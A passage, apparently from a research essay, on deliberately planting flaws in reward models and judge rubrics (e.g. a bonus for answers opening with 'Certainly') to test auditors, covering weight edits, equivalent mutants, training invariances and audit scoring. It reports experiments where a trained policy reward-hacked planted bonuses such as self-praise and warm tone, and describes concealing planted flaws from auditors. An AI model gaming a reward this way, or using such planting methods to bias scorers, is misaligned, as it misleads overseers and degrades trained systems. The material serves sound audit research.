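A third option is to change the finished model directly. The easiest part to edit is the score head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal summary of an answer into a score. The summary is a long list of numbers h, and the head multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + c

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only w, and do so to remove biases. For a feature such as length, they find a direction C in which the summaries change as the feature changes. They then subtract part of the head that points in that direction:

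w' = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C + ε) · C

The small number ε prevents division by zero. With λ = 1, the head loses almost all its dependence on C. Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering validation accuracy by more than a fixed amount.

An experimenter can run the same operation in reverse. For the "Certainly" bonus, let d be the average summary of answers with the opening minus the average summary of the same answers without it. The new head is

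w' = w + b · d / (d · d)

On those answers, the average gap between the two versions grows by b · (d · d) / (d · d), which equals b. The increase for a single answer may be larger or smaller than b.

The side effect comes from other features that partly share the direction d. Suppose adding an exclamation mark moves the summary by e, and (d · e) / (d · d) is 0.3. With b = 2, adding one then also raises the score by 0.6 points. Some overlap of this kind is likely. Liu and colleagues trained internal measures of seven features, including length, confidence and emoji use, which had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the features they were meant to measure.

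A direction that detects a feature may also work poorly for changing the score. Liu and colleagues tried a second set of directions, taken from the part of their system that reconstructs the summaries. Edits along these directions raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by about half a point on average, while edits along C raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

Edits can also target neurons inside the network. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with features such as length or bold text. Most were in the early layers. Fixing fewer than 2% of neurons at their typical values made two reward models less sensitive to several of the features. Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point on each part of the benchmark RewardBench, and it fell on answers where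 a preference for more paragraphs would mislead the model. Someone planting a flaw through neurons would probably face the same weak control and interference between features.

Editing the weights puts the flaw in the model itself, so this method suits audits where the auditor may inspect activations. It is a poor choice if the auditor can download the original model, because subtracting one score head from the other would reveal the planted direction. The auditor would also see that the rest of the network was unchanged, which would show that someone had edited the head.

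### Altered instructions for a judge model

Some developers use a language model as a judge instead of a trained reward model, and give it written instructions or a rubric. An experimenter can plant a flaw in the judge by adding a sentence to that text, such as "Give higher marks to answers that open with 'Certainly'."

This takes a minute and needs no training, but the experimenter controls only the wording. The judge may ignore the sentence on difficult questions, apply it too strongly on easy ones, or apply it to "Sure" as well. If the judge scores in whole points from 1 to 10, it can only give a half-point bonus by occasionally adding a full point. A longer instruction can also affect how the judge applies its other criteria. Anyone who can read the instructions will see the flaw, and a judge that explains its scores may mention it. A wrapper around the judge's score is better when the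 size of the bonus matters.

### Strength, prevalence, conditions and direction

The strength of a flaw depends on the spread of the model's scores. A flaw that shifts scores by two points is strong if the answers to a typical prompt differ by half a point, but weak if they differ by ten. An experimenter who uses several reward models should therefore set b as a multiple of the standard deviation of scores among answers to the same prompt.

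Biases measured in existing reward models suggest how strong a realistic planted flaw should be. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that the Skywork model gave an average bonus of 2.52 points for invented details in answers about events that never happened. Triple spaces between words added 0.41 points in one batch of prompts. An experimenter who planted only ten-point bonuses in that model would be testing audits on flaws far larger than either of these.

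Prevalence is the share of answers to which the flaw applies. If 1% of answers open with "Certainly", an auditor who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing none. If 5% do, the chance is below 1%. A feature in nearly every answer is also hard to spot, because there are few answers without it for comparison. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search was most likely to suggest a planted feature when its prevalence was moderate. Prevalence also depends on who writes the answers. One language model may open with "Certainly" very often and another almost never, so the experimenter should measure prevalence on the answers the auditor will use.

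The wrapper can include a condition that limits the flaw to certain prompts, for example by setting A to 1 only if the answer opens with "Certainly" and the question is about medicine. If 10% of prompts are medical and 5% of answers open this way, the flaw affects about one answer in 200. Conditional flaws also occur naturally. The Skywork model strongly favours lists when users ask for a how-to guide, but shows no such preference on a broad mix of prompts.

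A flaw's direction is how it changes the ranking. An unearned reward adds points for something irrelevant, a missed fault cancels the penalty for a real error, and a reversed preference puts worse answers above better ones. The table shows all three for the egg question, with an original model that ignores the opening.

| Answer | Original score | Unearned reward | Missed fault | Reversed preference |
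|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten minutes." | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Certainly! Ten minutes." | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Three minutes." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Certainly! Three minutes." | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An auditor who adds "Certainly" only to correct answers will find the unearned reward and the reversed preference but not the missed fault, which changes the scores of wrong answers only. The missed fault is also harder to plant, because the wrapper has to know which answers are wrong.

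### Where a catalogue of operators should come from

Experimenters who invent flaws freely tend to choose ones that are easy to describe and program. Records of real faults are a better source, and software researchers have already built mutation operators from them. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool of the same name that uses such operators for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Earlier tools for that field relied partly on operators with no basis in observed faults.

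The team collected 2,787 posts and code records in which developers discussed faults. Two people labelled each one. Their agreement was low at first (0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.926 after they discussed their differences. The labelling produced 48 types of fault, from which the team derived 15 operators. One of these ends training too early, which is a common mistake. The team programmed eight of the 15, leaving out those that needed custom code for every task.

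Thomas and colleagues also dropped any mutant that failed in more than 90% of the training situations that the original handled successfully, since almost any test would catch it. The remaining mutants separated strong tests from weak ones considerably better than those of an earlier tool, and much of the improvement came from the newly identified fault types. The earlier tool also based some of its operators on real faults, so this was not purely a comparison of real faults with invented ones.

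No comparable collection of fault reports exists for reward models, but researchers have measured many of their biases. The study by Fein and colleagues covers five models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. Each finding suggests an operator.

| Flaw | What Fein and colleagues found | Possible operator |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, and several newer models marked them down | Add or subtract points for every hundred words |
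| Sycophancy | On questions they could otherwise answer, the models sided with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases | Add points if the answer agrees with the user's stated opinion |
| Overconfidence | All five preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one | Subtract points for phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" |
| Answer order | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of an option in a list | Add points if the answer picks the last option |
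| Model-specific style | Scores rose or fell with an answer's resemblance to the writing of particular language models | Add points for resemblance to one language model's writing |

Details of the measurements help set the strength and direction of a planted flaw. To test for length bias, the team used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words, then with a padded correct one of 477 words. An ideal model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. To test for overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, which lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. The style effect was weak overall, with an average correlation of about 0.1, but correlations for individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

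The flaws also differ in where an experimenter can plant them. An edit to the score head should be able to produce the length, hedging and order biases, which Fein and colleagues reduced by removing a direction from the activations. For sycophancy, removing a direction also made the models less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right, so altered data or a wrapper that uses a language model as a detector would be more suitable. Simple features don't require a language model to detect. Shinoda and colleagues measure five by counting: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of words in the answer that also appear in the prompt.

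A catalogue also needs a rule for which flaws to include. He et al. use a suitable one when they look for biases in a reward model. An explanation must pass their two tests of adding and removing the feature, and it must also come from a case where the model's scores contradicted a clear human preference, which excludes harmless preferences of the model.

Even a careful catalogue contains only flaws that somebody has already found. It also favours auditors who know the literature, including language models that may have seen these papers in training. Unusual combinations, such as a length bonus that applies only to questions about cooking, can reduce this advantage.

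### Checks before the audit

The experimenter first has to confirm that the flaw is present at the intended strength. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's measure of bias strength works well for this. A language model rewrites each answer in two versions, one with the feature and one without, changing as little else as possible. The bias strength is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. Since rewriting can introduce other changes, Wang and colleagues used three rewriting models from different companies. The experimenter should measure the bias strength of the original reward model and the flawed copy on the same pairs, then subtract the original's from the copy's. If "Certainly" lowers the score by 0.3 points in the original and raises it by 1.7 in the flawed copy, the planted flaw has a strength of 2.

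The number of pairs matters when a flaw is planted by retraining, because its effect varies from answer to answer. If that effect has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 200 pairs are enough to estimate the average effect to within about 0.2 points, which is precise enough for a bonus of 2 points but not for one of 0.3.

The experimenter next checks that planting the flaw changed nothing else. With a wrapper, this only requires rescoring some answers that lack the feature and confirming that their scores are unchanged. Retraining shifts every score slightly. Comparing two clean models trained with different random seeds shows how large a shift to expect from training alone.

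Benchmark accuracy is too coarse for this check. If 1% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 had an answer that opened with "Certainly", the planted bonus could change the outcome for at most 19 prompts, and an accidental flaw of similar rarity would be just as hard to see. Scores can also shift while the ranking stays nearly the same. When Fein and colleagues removed several biases at once, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, but the gap between the scores of good and bad answers generally narrowed. More generally, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that ranking accuracy and many related statistics, computed on a fixed set of answers, can be the same in situations where correcting a bias has opposite effects on the trained policy.

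A better check is to measure the strength of every bias in the catalogue, in both the clean control and the flawed copy, and look for differences other than the planted one. If the copy with the "Certainly" bonus also gives 0.6 points more for exclamation marks than the control does, the experimenter can repeat the planting or add this second preference to the list of planted flaws. Otherwise, an auditor who correctly reports the preference would seem to have raised a false alarm.

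Finally, the auditor must not be able to see how the flaw was planted. A wrapper should run on a server that returns only the score. It should also take the same time for every answer, because a detector that runs only on some prompts would cause telltale delays. File names, dates and training logs can reveal as much as the code. If the flaw was planted by editing weights that the auditor can access, the clean control needs a comparable harmless edit.

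The sample answers given to the auditor can also reveal the flaw. If "Certainly" appears often in one copy's samples and rarely in the others', the auditor can guess the feature without looking at the scores. *How to train your model organism* (2026) avoids a similar problem in a clinical audit by adding random patient ethnicities to the control questions, so that the mention of ethnicity doesn't point to a racial bias. For reward models, the experimenter can give the auditor the same prompts and answers for every copy, including the clean ones, so that only the scores differ.

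## Planted flaws that change nothing that matters

A planted flaw can pass every check before the audit and still not affect the policy that developers train with the reward model. An auditor who doesn't report such a flaw has arguably missed nothing important. Software testers face a similar problem with equivalent mutants. No test can detect these, so testers exclude them from the mutation score.

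For example, a function can find the larger of two numbers by returning a if a > b and b otherwise. If a tool changes > to ≥, the two versions take different paths only when a equals b. The changed version then returns a instead of b, but these are the same number, so every test gives the same result for both versions.

Equivalence is harder to see in larger programs. *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants*, by Schuler and Zeller, describes a mutant of the Java library XStream in which one operator in a condition, &, became |. The new condition is always true, while the original can be false. But the program only reaches this line when a certain variable is true, and it only sets that variable when the original condition holds. Both versions therefore behave the same way, but a tester has to read code elsewhere in the program to find this out.

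### Why no tool can recognise them all

Equivalence is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly tell, for every mutant, whether it behaves the same as the original. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, meaning a changed program that behaves the same as the original. For any program H, we can write a second program that runs H and then prints 0. One of the operators that Schuler and Zeller use replaces a constant X with X + 1, so it can change the 0 to 1. If H stops, the original then prints 0 and the mutant prints 1. If H runs forever, neither reaches that last step, so they are equivalent. Such a tool could therefore decide whether any program H stops, which Turing proved impossible.

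A tool can still decide many individual cases. The easiest check is to compile the original and the mutant with an optimising compiler and compare the machine code. If it is identical, the two programs are equivalent, but equivalent programs can also compile to different machine code.

Testers have to review the remaining cases by hand. Schuler and Zeller reviewed 140 mutants that had survived testing, 20 from each of seven Java programs, and found that 63 (45%) were equivalent. A decision took almost 15 minutes on average, and the slowest took 130 minutes.

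Better tests make this problem worse by raising the share of surviving mutants that are equivalent. About 7.4% of all mutants in the study were equivalent, or 74 in every 1,000. If 90 of the other mutants in that 1,000 also survive, 45% of the survivors are equivalent. If the tester then adds tests that kill half of those 90, the share rises to 62%.

Schuler and Zeller also tried to predict whether a mutant was equivalent from its effect on the program's execution. Their tool counted how often each statement ran, and flagged a mutant if any count changed outside the mutated method. Of the flagged mutants, 75% were not equivalent, compared with 55% of the whole sample. But the tool flagged only 56% of the non-equivalent mutants, so a tester who relied on it would have ignored many useful ones.

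### Three levels of equivalence for reward models

A reward model's scores affect users only through training, and training ignores some differences between scores. A flawed copy r' can therefore be equivalent to the original r at three levels:

1. **Same scores.** r'(x, y) = r(x, y) for every prompt x and answer y.
2. **Same rankings.** For each prompt, r' and r put all possible answers in the same order.
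3. **Same trained policy.** Training on r' produces the same policy as training on r.

If a bug keeps a wrapper's detector from ever firing, all scores stay the same, and the experimenter would discover this when checking the bias's strength. A flaw that changes the scores but not the policy would pass that check.

Two reward models with the same rankings can produce different policies, depending on how developers use them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this by representing the use of a reward function R as a function g, such as the one that maps R to its optimal policy. Replacing R1 with R2 is harmless for that use if g(R1) = g(R2), but it may be harmful for another use.

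### Bonuses that depend only on the prompt

Suppose the flawed copy adds a number c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, such as 3 points for every answer to a medical question. Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same, because c(x) cancels:

[r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

The trained policy also stays the same under the standard training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting policy π_ref:

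maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over the policy's answers, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of π_ref. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the policy that maximises this objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

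Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum.

Adding c(x) to every score multiplies both each exponential and Z(x) by exp(c(x) / β), so the factor cancels and π* stays the same.

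An auditor who compares scores across prompts might still report that the reward model gives higher scores to medical answers. That would be correct, but the policy can't use the bonus to raise its reward because it doesn't choose the questions. The bonus would matter if developers also used the scores to compare answers to different prompts, for example by keeping all answers above 4 points as training examples.

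The same cancellation can make an experimenter count one flaw twice. Adding 2 points to answers that open with "Certainly" leads to the same policy as subtracting 2 points from all other answers, because the second set of scores is the first set minus 2. Papadakis and colleagues use the term "duplicated mutants" for mutants like these, which are equivalent to each other but not to the original.

### Changes that keep the ranking

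A strictly increasing transformation changes the scores but not their order. It therefore has no effect on best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) describes a method for training a policy to imitate this selection. The method's objective depends only on the ranking, so the transformation doesn't change it either.

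Doubling every score keeps the ranking of answers but can change the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose the egg question has only two possible answers, "Ten minutes." with 1.5 points and "Three minutes." with 0, and the starting policy gives them equal probability. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the right answer, "Ten minutes.", 82% of the time. Doubling both scores raises this to 95%, as halving β would.

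Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, responds differently again. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, explain, the algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and converts their scores into advantages:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Doubling every score leaves the advantages unchanged, because it doubles both the numerator and the denominator. In groups of two, only the ranking matters, because the better answer always gets 1 and the worse one −1. In larger groups, the spacing between scores matters too. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a transformation changes the 2 to 10, the advantages become −0.82,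 −0.59 and 1.41, so training makes the middle answer less likely.

| Change to the scores | Bradley-Terry probabilities | Best-of-n choice | KL-regularised optimum | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add c(x), which depends only on the prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Double every score | Can change | Same | Can change | Same |
| Apply another strictly increasing transformation | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change, except in groups of two |
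| Add a bonus for a feature of the answer | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

### Rewards spread over several steps

A bonus that depends only on the prompt, such as 3 points for any prompt about medicine, may stop being harmless in a long conversation. The prompt for the fifth answer includes the policy's first four answers, so the policy can earn the bonus by steering the conversation towards medicine.

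Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that is safe even over many steps. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each situation s. When the policy moves from s to s', add

γ · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, the additions over a whole episode sum to the final potential minus the starting potential, since everything in between cancels. If the final potential is always 0, the total depends only on the starting situation, which the policy doesn't control.

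Suppose a reward model scores an answer word by word. It adds 1 point when the answer opens with "Certainly" and takes the point away when the answer ends. An auditor who looked at the scores for individual words would see a clear reward for the opening, but a policy that maximises the total score gains nothing from it. If the reward model never took the point away, it would have a real flaw.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, so an experimenter must know something about the environment to call one harmless. Even potential-based shaping guarantees only the same optimum. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. Learners with different initial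 estimates may reach the same optimum by different routes, so stopping training early could leave them with different policies.

Skalse and colleagues determined exactly which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of policy the same. One kind, which resembles the KL-regularised optimum, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's long-term value. These policies stay the same only under potential-based shaping and changes that preserve the average immediate reward of every action. A policy that always takes the best action is also unaffected by other changes, such as doubling every reward.

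When chance plays a part, the ranking of outcomes alone may not determine the best action. Suppose one reply leads to a conversation worth 5 points, while another leads to 0 or 8 points with equal probability, depending on the user. The first reply has the higher average score, 5 compared with 4. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but the second reply then has the higher average, 32 compared with 25.

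Skalse and colleagues also show that equivalence may not carry over to a new environment. Two reward functions can agree on the average reward of every action in one environment and disagree almost arbitrarily in another wherever actions have different consequences. This can happen only if the reward depends on what happens after an action, as it would if a reward model scored a conversation by the user's next message.

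### A small bonus that can dominate

Most planted flaws are not exactly equivalent to anything, but their effect may be too small to notice. For a fixed bonus b on a feature, the formula for π* gives the size of the effect. The bonus multiplies the weight of every answer with the feature by exp(b / β) and leaves all other weights alone. The odds of the feature, meaning its probability divided by the probability of its absence, therefore follow a simple rule:

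odds with the flaw = odds without the flaw · exp(b / β)

The odds without the flaw are those of a policy trained on the clean reward model. Suppose these odds are 1 in 10,000 and the bonus is 0.5 points.

| β | exp(b / β) | Share of answers with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 69% |

Changing β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a rare oddity into the policy's usual behaviour, although the reward model and its flaw stay the same. These settings are ordinary. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising. The feature appears in half of all answers when b / β equals the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe the general effect, in which linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

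With best-of-n, the feature's rarity limits the damage. Even if the bonus is so large that an answer with the feature always wins, at least one of the n answers must have the feature for it to appear in the output. If one answer in 10,000 has it, the chance of this is 0.16% for n = 16 and 9.5% for n = 1,000.

Other things the reward model measures can also offset the bonus. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), stronger optimisation makes a behaviour more common if high-scoring answers from the starting policy show it disproportionately often. If answers that open with "Certainly" would otherwise score half a point lower than other answers, a bonus of 0.5 only makes the scores equal.

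All these calculations assume that the policy has reached its optimum, but real training may stop well before that. With GRPO, a rare feature may take a long time to become common, because a bonus for it affects the advantages only if some answers in a group have the feature and others don't. If 1 in 10,000 answers has the feature, about 1 in 1,250 groups of eight would contain such an answer.

### What happened when a policy trained on planted flaws

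The bonuses that Wang, Hao and colleagues added to a rubric scorer show how much these conditions matter. Their training environment, called CHERRL, uses two judges, both based on the language model Qwen3.5-27B, and computes the reward as

J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b_target

where J_unbiased is the first judge's grade on a scale from 0 to 1, b_target is 1 if the second judge detects the planted feature and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The team tracked both parts separately. The clean grade stands in for true quality, although the first judge may have biases of its own. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their grades differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

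The two datasets were VerInstruct, for following instructions, and HealthBench, for medical questions. The four features were particular words, a warm tone with phrases such as good wishes, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout.

The team measured the average gap between J_biased and J_unbiased and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They dated the start of hacking to the first training step where both measurements passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and used the most common starting step.

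| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | Step 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | Step 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | Step 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
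| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | Layout | No hacking | – |

The policy exploited the bonus for tone before any other on medical questions, but never did so on the instruction-following tasks in VerInstruct. An experimenter who had tried only VerInstruct might have called the flaw harmless. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy would have found the two unused bonuses with much longer training.

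They explain the different starting times with an odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. The ratio for self-praise was 0.53, so its odds were about half as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones. Ordinary training rewards successful answers along with whatever features they have, so a feature with a high ratio spreads even before the policy has learned to exploit the bonus.

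The six ratios in the table fit this explanation fairly well, and within each dataset a higher ratio always goes with an earlier start. But the team's other runs, with α set to 0.3 and 1.0, fit it poorly. At 0.3, the layout feature on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than the word feature on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), yet hacking began at step 316 for layout and step 133 for words. The order was also wrong at 1.0. The odds ratio may help compare features within one dataset, but the evidence for using it across datasets is weak.

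A larger bonus did make hacking start earlier. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start from step 133 to step 70 for words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for layout on VerInstruct. It had little effect on how fast the layout habit spread, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at every α. The policy, Qwen3-4B, may have had trouble producing the layout. When asked for it directly, the model produced it in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. GRPO's normalisation may also have contributed, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the bonus's size when the answers in a group differ only in whether they earn it. The exp(b / β) rule does not apply exactly here either, because GRPO leads to a different final policy, as Vojnovic and Yun show.

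The flaws that the policy exploited did different amounts of damage. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the policy's score by 4.6 points. The score still rose by 1.6 points with the bonus for words and by 0.4 with the bonus for tone. Only the bonus for self-praise left the policy worse than before training. On VerInstruct, all three exploited flaws left the policy worse at following instructions than before training.

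### Finding the exploitation in training logs

The team also built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate clean grades and bonuses. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy has learned to exploit, and narrows down the training step at which the exploitation began.

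Across the six hacked runs, the agent's estimates were off from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps with one underlying model and 167 with another. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. The agent cost about 5 cents per run with the first model, while Claude Code cost about $1.50 with the larger Claude models. One of the two simple monitors also had access to the scores, but it missed as many runs as the other.

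These results show whether the agent found the right time, but not whether it identified the right flaw. In the HealthBench run that rewarded self-praise, one version of the agent was off by one step but described the problem as a formatting template. In the run that rewarded a warm tone, the same version was off by 15 steps and attributed the problem to growing length. Developers who relied on either explanation would try to fix the wrong thing. All six runs contained hacking, so the totals also don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

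Training logs can only reveal flaws that a policy has already started to exploit. The bonus for tone on VerInstruct left no trace in the logs, so only an audit of the scorer could have found it.

### Whether a harmless miss should count

Arguably, an audit of that scorer should not lose points for failing to report the bonus for tone. Developers commission audits to prevent bad policies, and this flaw didn't produce one. An auditor with limited time should concentrate on flaws that are likely to do damage, and a score that treats all flaws alike rewards long lists of trivial findings. Testers leave equivalent mutants out of the mutation score by the same reasoning.

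However, observing that no policy exploited a flaw is much weaker evidence than a proof of equivalence. The observation covers only a few training runs with a particular policy, β and set of prompts. If three independent runs show no exploitation, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers also reuse reward models, and a stronger policy might readily produce a feature that Qwen3-4B almost never produced. Similarly, in mutation testing, a mutant that has survived every test so far may be killed by the next one.

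If the experimenter disclosed the policy, the prompts and β, the auditor's task included judging which flaws matter, and leaving a harmless one out of the report may have been a good decision. An auditor who received only the reward model had no way to tell whether the bonus was harmless, and should have reported it.

A reasonable rule is to leave a flaw out of the score only when a proof shows that it makes no difference to the intended use. Bonuses that depend only on the prompt qualify under KL-regularised training, and so do strictly increasing transformations of the reward under best-of-n. For the flaws that remain, the experimenter can report separately how many of the missed ones a policy exploited in test runs. An audit that missed the bonus for tone would lose a point, but readers would see that the flaw did no damage on VerInstruct.

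The experimenter should apply the rule to every planted flaw before seeing the auditor's report. In software, testers only need to check the mutants that no test caught, since a caught mutant cannot be equivalent to the original program. But an auditor can correctly report a bonus that makes no difference to training. Suppose an audit finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, and that 3 of the 12 found and 4 of the 8 missed are provably harmless. Leaving out all seven harmless flaws gives a score of 9 out of 13, or 69%. Leaving out only the four that the auditor missed overstates the score, at 12 out of 16, or 75%.

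Finding ineffective flaws early enough to replace them is better still. One of the planted flaws in the clinical audit was redrawn, and some of the models in AuditBench, a collection of language models trained to have hidden behaviours, failed a check for the behaviour they were supposed to have.

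## How an audit is scored against planted flaws

Even after the experimenter has removed the flaws that make no difference, an audit is hard to score by simple counting. The auditor describes flaws in words, may do better or worse on the next run, and usually reports other things besides the planted flaw.

### Matching a report to a flaw

Suppose the planted flaw adds two points to answers that open with "Certainly", and the auditor reports that the reward model "likes friendly openings". The auditor has noticed the right part of the answer, but the description is too broad because it also implies a bonus for "Hi there!", which gets none. Whether the report counts as finding the flaw depends on the matching rule.

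The strictest rules require the report to state a specific fact. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the auditor had to end its reply with a machine-readable block of data. If the experimenters had reversed the effect of a risk factor, the report had to name that factor. If they had planted a sudden step in risk, it had to name the right input and direction and locate the step to within 10% of the input's range. The experimenters fixed these rules before training any model. A similar rule for the "Certainly" bonus would require the report to name that word.

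Another kind of rule compares the cases that the report describes with the cases that the flaw affects. For flaws that affected a group of patients, the clinical audit used the Jaccard index, which is the number of cases in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A match required an index of at least 0.5. Suppose the flaw is a preference for answers that open with "Certainly", and the report describes it as a preference for friendly openings. If 200 of 1,000 sample answers have a friendly opening, including all 50 that open with "Certainly", the index is 50 / 200, or 0.25, and the report fails.

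The index also penalises reports that are too narrow. If an auditor reports the bonus only for medical answers, and these make up 10 of the 50, the index is 0.2. The automated search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy produced one such narrow report, that the Skywork model favours short quotations attributed to a named official. When they checked further, they found that it favours invented details in general.

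The third option is to have a language model judge whether the report matches the planted flaw. This works for any flaw that someone can describe, but the result depends on the judge's instructions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) told their judge to accept only a prediction that "strongly implies the true quirk" and to reject vague or general ones. They also told the auditor to name the specific behaviour and what triggers it. Without that instruction, an auditor who found the "Certainly" bonus might report it as a preference for friendly openings, not knowing that the judge would reject this as too vague.

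The table shows how much the rule can matter in a hypothetical audit of 20 copies, each with a different flaw. It sorts the auditor's best report on each copy by precision. The examples are for the "Certainly" copy. The loose judge accepts any report on a related subject.

| Best report | Copies | Exact rule | Jaccard of at least 0.5 | Loose judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adds points for opening with 'Certainly'" | 8 | Match | Match | Match |
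| "Likes eager one-word openings" | 3 | No match | Match | Match |
| "Likes friendly openings" | 5 | No match | No match | Match |
| Nothing related | 4 | No match | No match | No match |
| **Detection rate** | 20 | **40%** | **55%** | **80%** |

Allowing more guesses also raises the score. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors into scientific papers, producing 713 flawed versions. It then asked five models for a ranked list of the passages in each version that were likely to contain the error. GPT 5 found 19.2% of the errors with three guesses and 39.1% with ten. The order of the models also changed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro beating Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three guesses (15.7% against 12.6%) but losing with ten (19.8% against 21.5%).

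A lucky guess is probably rare when the error could be anywhere in a long paper. It is a bigger risk in audits of reward models, because the list of well-known biases is short. An auditor could skip querying the copies and submit the same ten guesses for each, including length, flattery, confident wording and friendly openings. AuditBench also allowed ten guesses, and its main protection against lucky matches was a strict judge.

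To measure how often reports match a planted flaw by chance, the experimenter can compare each copy's reports with the flaw planted in a different copy. If the audit scores 80% with the correct pairing and 30% with the shuffled one, the matching rule is too loose or the auditor is allowed too many guesses.

### Why a kill is a matter of probability

An ordinary program gives the same output every time, so one run of a test shows whether the test kills a mutant. But two neural networks trained on the same data with different random seeds will disagree on some inputs, so a difference between the original and the mutant may come from the seed rather than the mutation.

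DeepCrime, a mutation tool for neural networks, deals with this by training several copies of both the original and the mutant and comparing the two groups' accuracies. It counts a mutant as killed if the p-value is below 0.05 and the difference between the averages is at least half a standard deviation. *MuFF* (2025), which presents a tool for mutating networks after training, uses the same definition.

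Even this verdict depends partly on luck, as Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol showed in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They trained 200 copies of a network that reads handwritten digits, and another 200 at each of five levels of damage, created by deleting some of the training data. They then repeatedly drew 20 undamaged copies and 20 others and applied DeepCrime's test.

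| Training data deleted | Chance that the test declares a mutant |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

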